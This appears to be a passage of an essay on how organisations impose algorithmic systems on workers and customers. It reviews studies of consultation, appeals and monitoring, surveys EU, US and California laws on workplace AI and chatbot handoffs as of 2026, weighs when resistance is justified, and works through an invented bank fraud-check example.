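*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) describes the classic field experiment on consultation, in which an American pyjama factory changed how its pieceworkers did their jobs. The company simply told one group about the change. That group deliberately restricted output and quarrelled with supervisors, and 17% quit within 40 days. Two other groups helped design the new job. Their output soon recovered and then exceeded its old level, and nobody quit.

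The groups had only 7 to 18 members and might have differed in temperament. But when the company later moved the remaining members of the resentful group to another job and let them help plan it, they adapted quickly too. This is some of the most direct evidence that having a say reduces deliberate resistance. It isn't conclusive, because French and colleagues (1960) found no effect on output when they repeated the study in a Norwegian shoe factory.

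Management had already decided that costs must fall, but the pyjama workers had a say in how to make the change. Real influence over part of a decision may therefore be enough, which is encouraging for operators that can't put the whole decision to a vote.

Appeals have less behavioural evidence behind them. Martin and Waldman found that an appeal could make a bad outcome seem more legitimate, but this is evidence about attitudes, not behaviour. Appeals should matter most to people the system has wrongly harmed, because an appeal removes a reason to retaliate. It also gives the operator a record of the system's errors. Appeals will fail if reviewers just repeat the software's answer, or if so many cheats appeal that honest people wait months.

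### Collecting less and punishing more

Limiting what a system collects can improve people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. In a phone factory Bernstein studied, curtains that hid workers from view raised output. This worked because the workers wanted to produce more, but privacy can also help workers who want to produce less.

Punishment deters some people. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Detectable theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how often a call-centre company checked its employees' claims. Some employees cheated more when checks became rarer, but many did not, and those who did tended to think the company treated them less well. An operator that treats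 people well may therefore need fewer checks.

A penalty can also replace a sense of obligation. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) had Israeli day-care centres fine parents for collecting their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. Harsh penalties are more likely to deepen a grievance when the detector often flags innocent people, so the operator should fix a detector like that before raising the penalty.

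### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments did not defer prohibitions already in force. The ban covers call-centre staff but not their customers, so a company may still use software to detect a caller's anger.

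The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text on deployers' duties, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. High-risk systems include most AI for hiring and for evaluating workers. But the amending regulation on EUR-Lex makes these duties apply only from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an employer could keep an old hiring filter running for years without giving this notice. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

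The Act also gives workers no general right to be consulted. Its Recital 92 leaves in place existing duties to inform and consult workers, which vary by country. German employers, for example, need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that monitors staff.

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a person merely approve the score doesn't avoid the rule.

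Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. California's privacy regulations require notice of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans from 1 January 2027. They also give people a right to opt out, with several exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human. New York City has required bias audits and advance notice for some hiring tools since 2023. Employers there must tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but needn't provide one. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Many of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, but applicants can't tell whether that is why a notice is missing.

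Rights to reach a human in customer service are newer. California's law requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request during business hours, or to schedule an appointment (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). Penalties are up to $5,000 at first, then up to $10,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version, which set the limit at five minutes, as too rigid. New York City has proposed a similar right that is not yet in force (Davy, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, 2026).

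Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has entitled consumers to request human help when a company uses a chatbot to explain a contract. In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson (2026) reported in July that Ireland was still implementing what appear to be these rules. A separate Payment Services Regulation should also guarantee human support for payment users, but in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected compliance to become mandatory only in the first half of 2028.

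### Earning legitimacy or managing its appearance

An operator earns legitimacy by giving people reasons to accept the system that would still convince them if they knew everything the operator knows. If it changes what people believe but not the system, it is only managing the appearance of legitimacy.

Managing appearances can work, at least for a while. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham, in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), studied Indian garment workers who had just received a disappointing pay rise. They invited a randomly chosen group to give feedback in an anonymous survey. Those workers were less likely to quit or miss work afterwards, although the survey did not change their pay. An unscrupulous employer could conclude that it can ask for feedback without acting on it.

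But the benefit of giving people a say may depend on whether they believe someone is listening. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say could leave people less satisfied with an unfair outcome if a peer also thought it unfair. Secrecy is also risky, because trust fell further in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

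Pi and colleagues identify six ways in which organisations respond to challenges: denying responsibility, denying or playing down harm, making the system harder to contest, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying or making strategic concessions. Some of these responses can be honest. For example, a hospital may be right that its algorithm is sound. Concessions are harder to judge from outside, but one should count as genuine if it changes what happens to the next person who complains.

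Customers who use a compulsory chatbot without complaint may have no better option, so their silence doesn't prove that the deployment is legitimate. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a similar point about companies such as Meta, which they argue follow European rules because breaking them is expensive.

### Can resistance be justified?

Mei and Broyde argue that the people subject to algorithmic power must authorise it through representative institutions. They also defend an individual right to refuse systems that intrude on conscience, even before any harm occurs. This right does not extend to sabotage. Their argument concerns governments, for example when they use software to allocate welfare. It applies less easily to a shop's chatbot, though a private system can be as hard to avoid as a public one if every employer or bank uses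 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether covert resistance is ever acceptable. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defended civil disobedience that is public, non-violent and addressed to the community's sense of justice. The San Francisco cone protesters come fairly close to this, despite their masks, but an applicant who hides keywords does not. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that covert or disruptive acts can also be justified against serious injustice. A worker who openly defies an employer's software can lose their job, so requiring openness protects the employer more than the worker.

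Resistance can also reveal a bad deployment. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically compared welfare recipients' benefits with their average income, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme ended after recipients exposed the error by openly challenging it in court. Covert resistance, however, can make a bad system look as if it works, as when warehouse workers kept their measured rates high by manipulating records.

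The main argument against resistance is that it often harms people other than the operator. An applicant who moves up a ranking by hiding text pushes an honest applicant down. A warehouse worker who takes the easy items leaves the hard ones to colleagues, and a disabled robotaxi can block an ambulance. A grievance against the operator doesn't justify harming other people. The case for resistance is strongest when the system does serious harm, open objection has failed or is too dangerous, and the act affects few people besides the operator.

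### A fraud check that people dislike

Suppose a bank uses AI to check first-time payments for scams, and most customers dislike it. In this invented example, 200 of the 100,000 first-time payments each month are scams, each worth €2,000. The check stops 120 of the scams, saving €240,000. It also wrongly delays 5% of the 99,800 honest payments, or 4,990.

About 98% of the customers stopped by the bank's payment check are honest, so the check can be unpopular and still work well. If each delay takes ten minutes, honest customers lose about 830 hours a month, and the check saves nearly €290 for every hour lost. Robodebt was also a payment check that people hated, but it produced false debts. The bank couldn't tell from complaints alone whether its check was working well or making similar mistakes, so it has to measure its errors and let outsiders verify the results.

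Evading this check is hard to justify. If a customer posts an answer that always gets a payment through, scammers can tell their victims to use it. If half of the scams the check would have stopped then succeeded, victims would lose another €120,000 a month. A customer has a better excuse for giving a false answer if the bank keeps blocking their rent payment and they can't reach a person, but sharing the trick would still put others at risk.

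The usual remedies also need adjusting. An opt-out would be dangerous because a swindler could persuade the victim to take it. Closing the accounts of customers who lie during the check would also be dangerous, since some of them are victims following a swindler's instructions. The bank would do better to explain what the check is for, connect blocked customers to a person within minutes, and reduce false alarms. Halving false alarms would mean about 2,500 fewer customers a month with a reason to be annoyed.

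The bank may soon have little choice but to keep some kind of fraud check on payments. According to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), the agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation requires providers to reimburse certain scam losses if they failed to take adequate steps against fraud. Customers could still have a say in how the bank checks payments.

### Questions to answer before an imposed rollout

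1. Does the system help the people who must use it, or only the average? A bot can shorten the average wait while most customers wait longer, as the gatekeeper arithmetic showed.
2. How would imposing it compare with offering it? Jabarian and Henkel assigned some applicants to AI and gave others a choice. An operator can do the same for a month and also count attempts to cheat.
3. Who was missing from the trial? Volunteers may be friendlier than other users or, as in Zurich, more inclined to cheat.
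4. What can the people affected still change? The pyjama workers cooperated after helping to design the new job, though not after merely hearing about it.
5. What happens to someone the system gets wrong? Bauer and Gill's borrowers moved towards false scores, so errors that nobody corrects may become self-confirming.
6. How many honest people will the safeguards accuse? DataSentinel flagged nearly all the honest resumes it checked.
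7. Where could resentment appear that the system doesn't measure? Belot and Schröder's students did the checked work more carefully under a large penalty, but returned it late.
8. What result would lead the operator to withdraw the system, and who outside the organisation could see that result? Without an answer, people harmed by a scheme like Robodebt may have to go to court to stop it.
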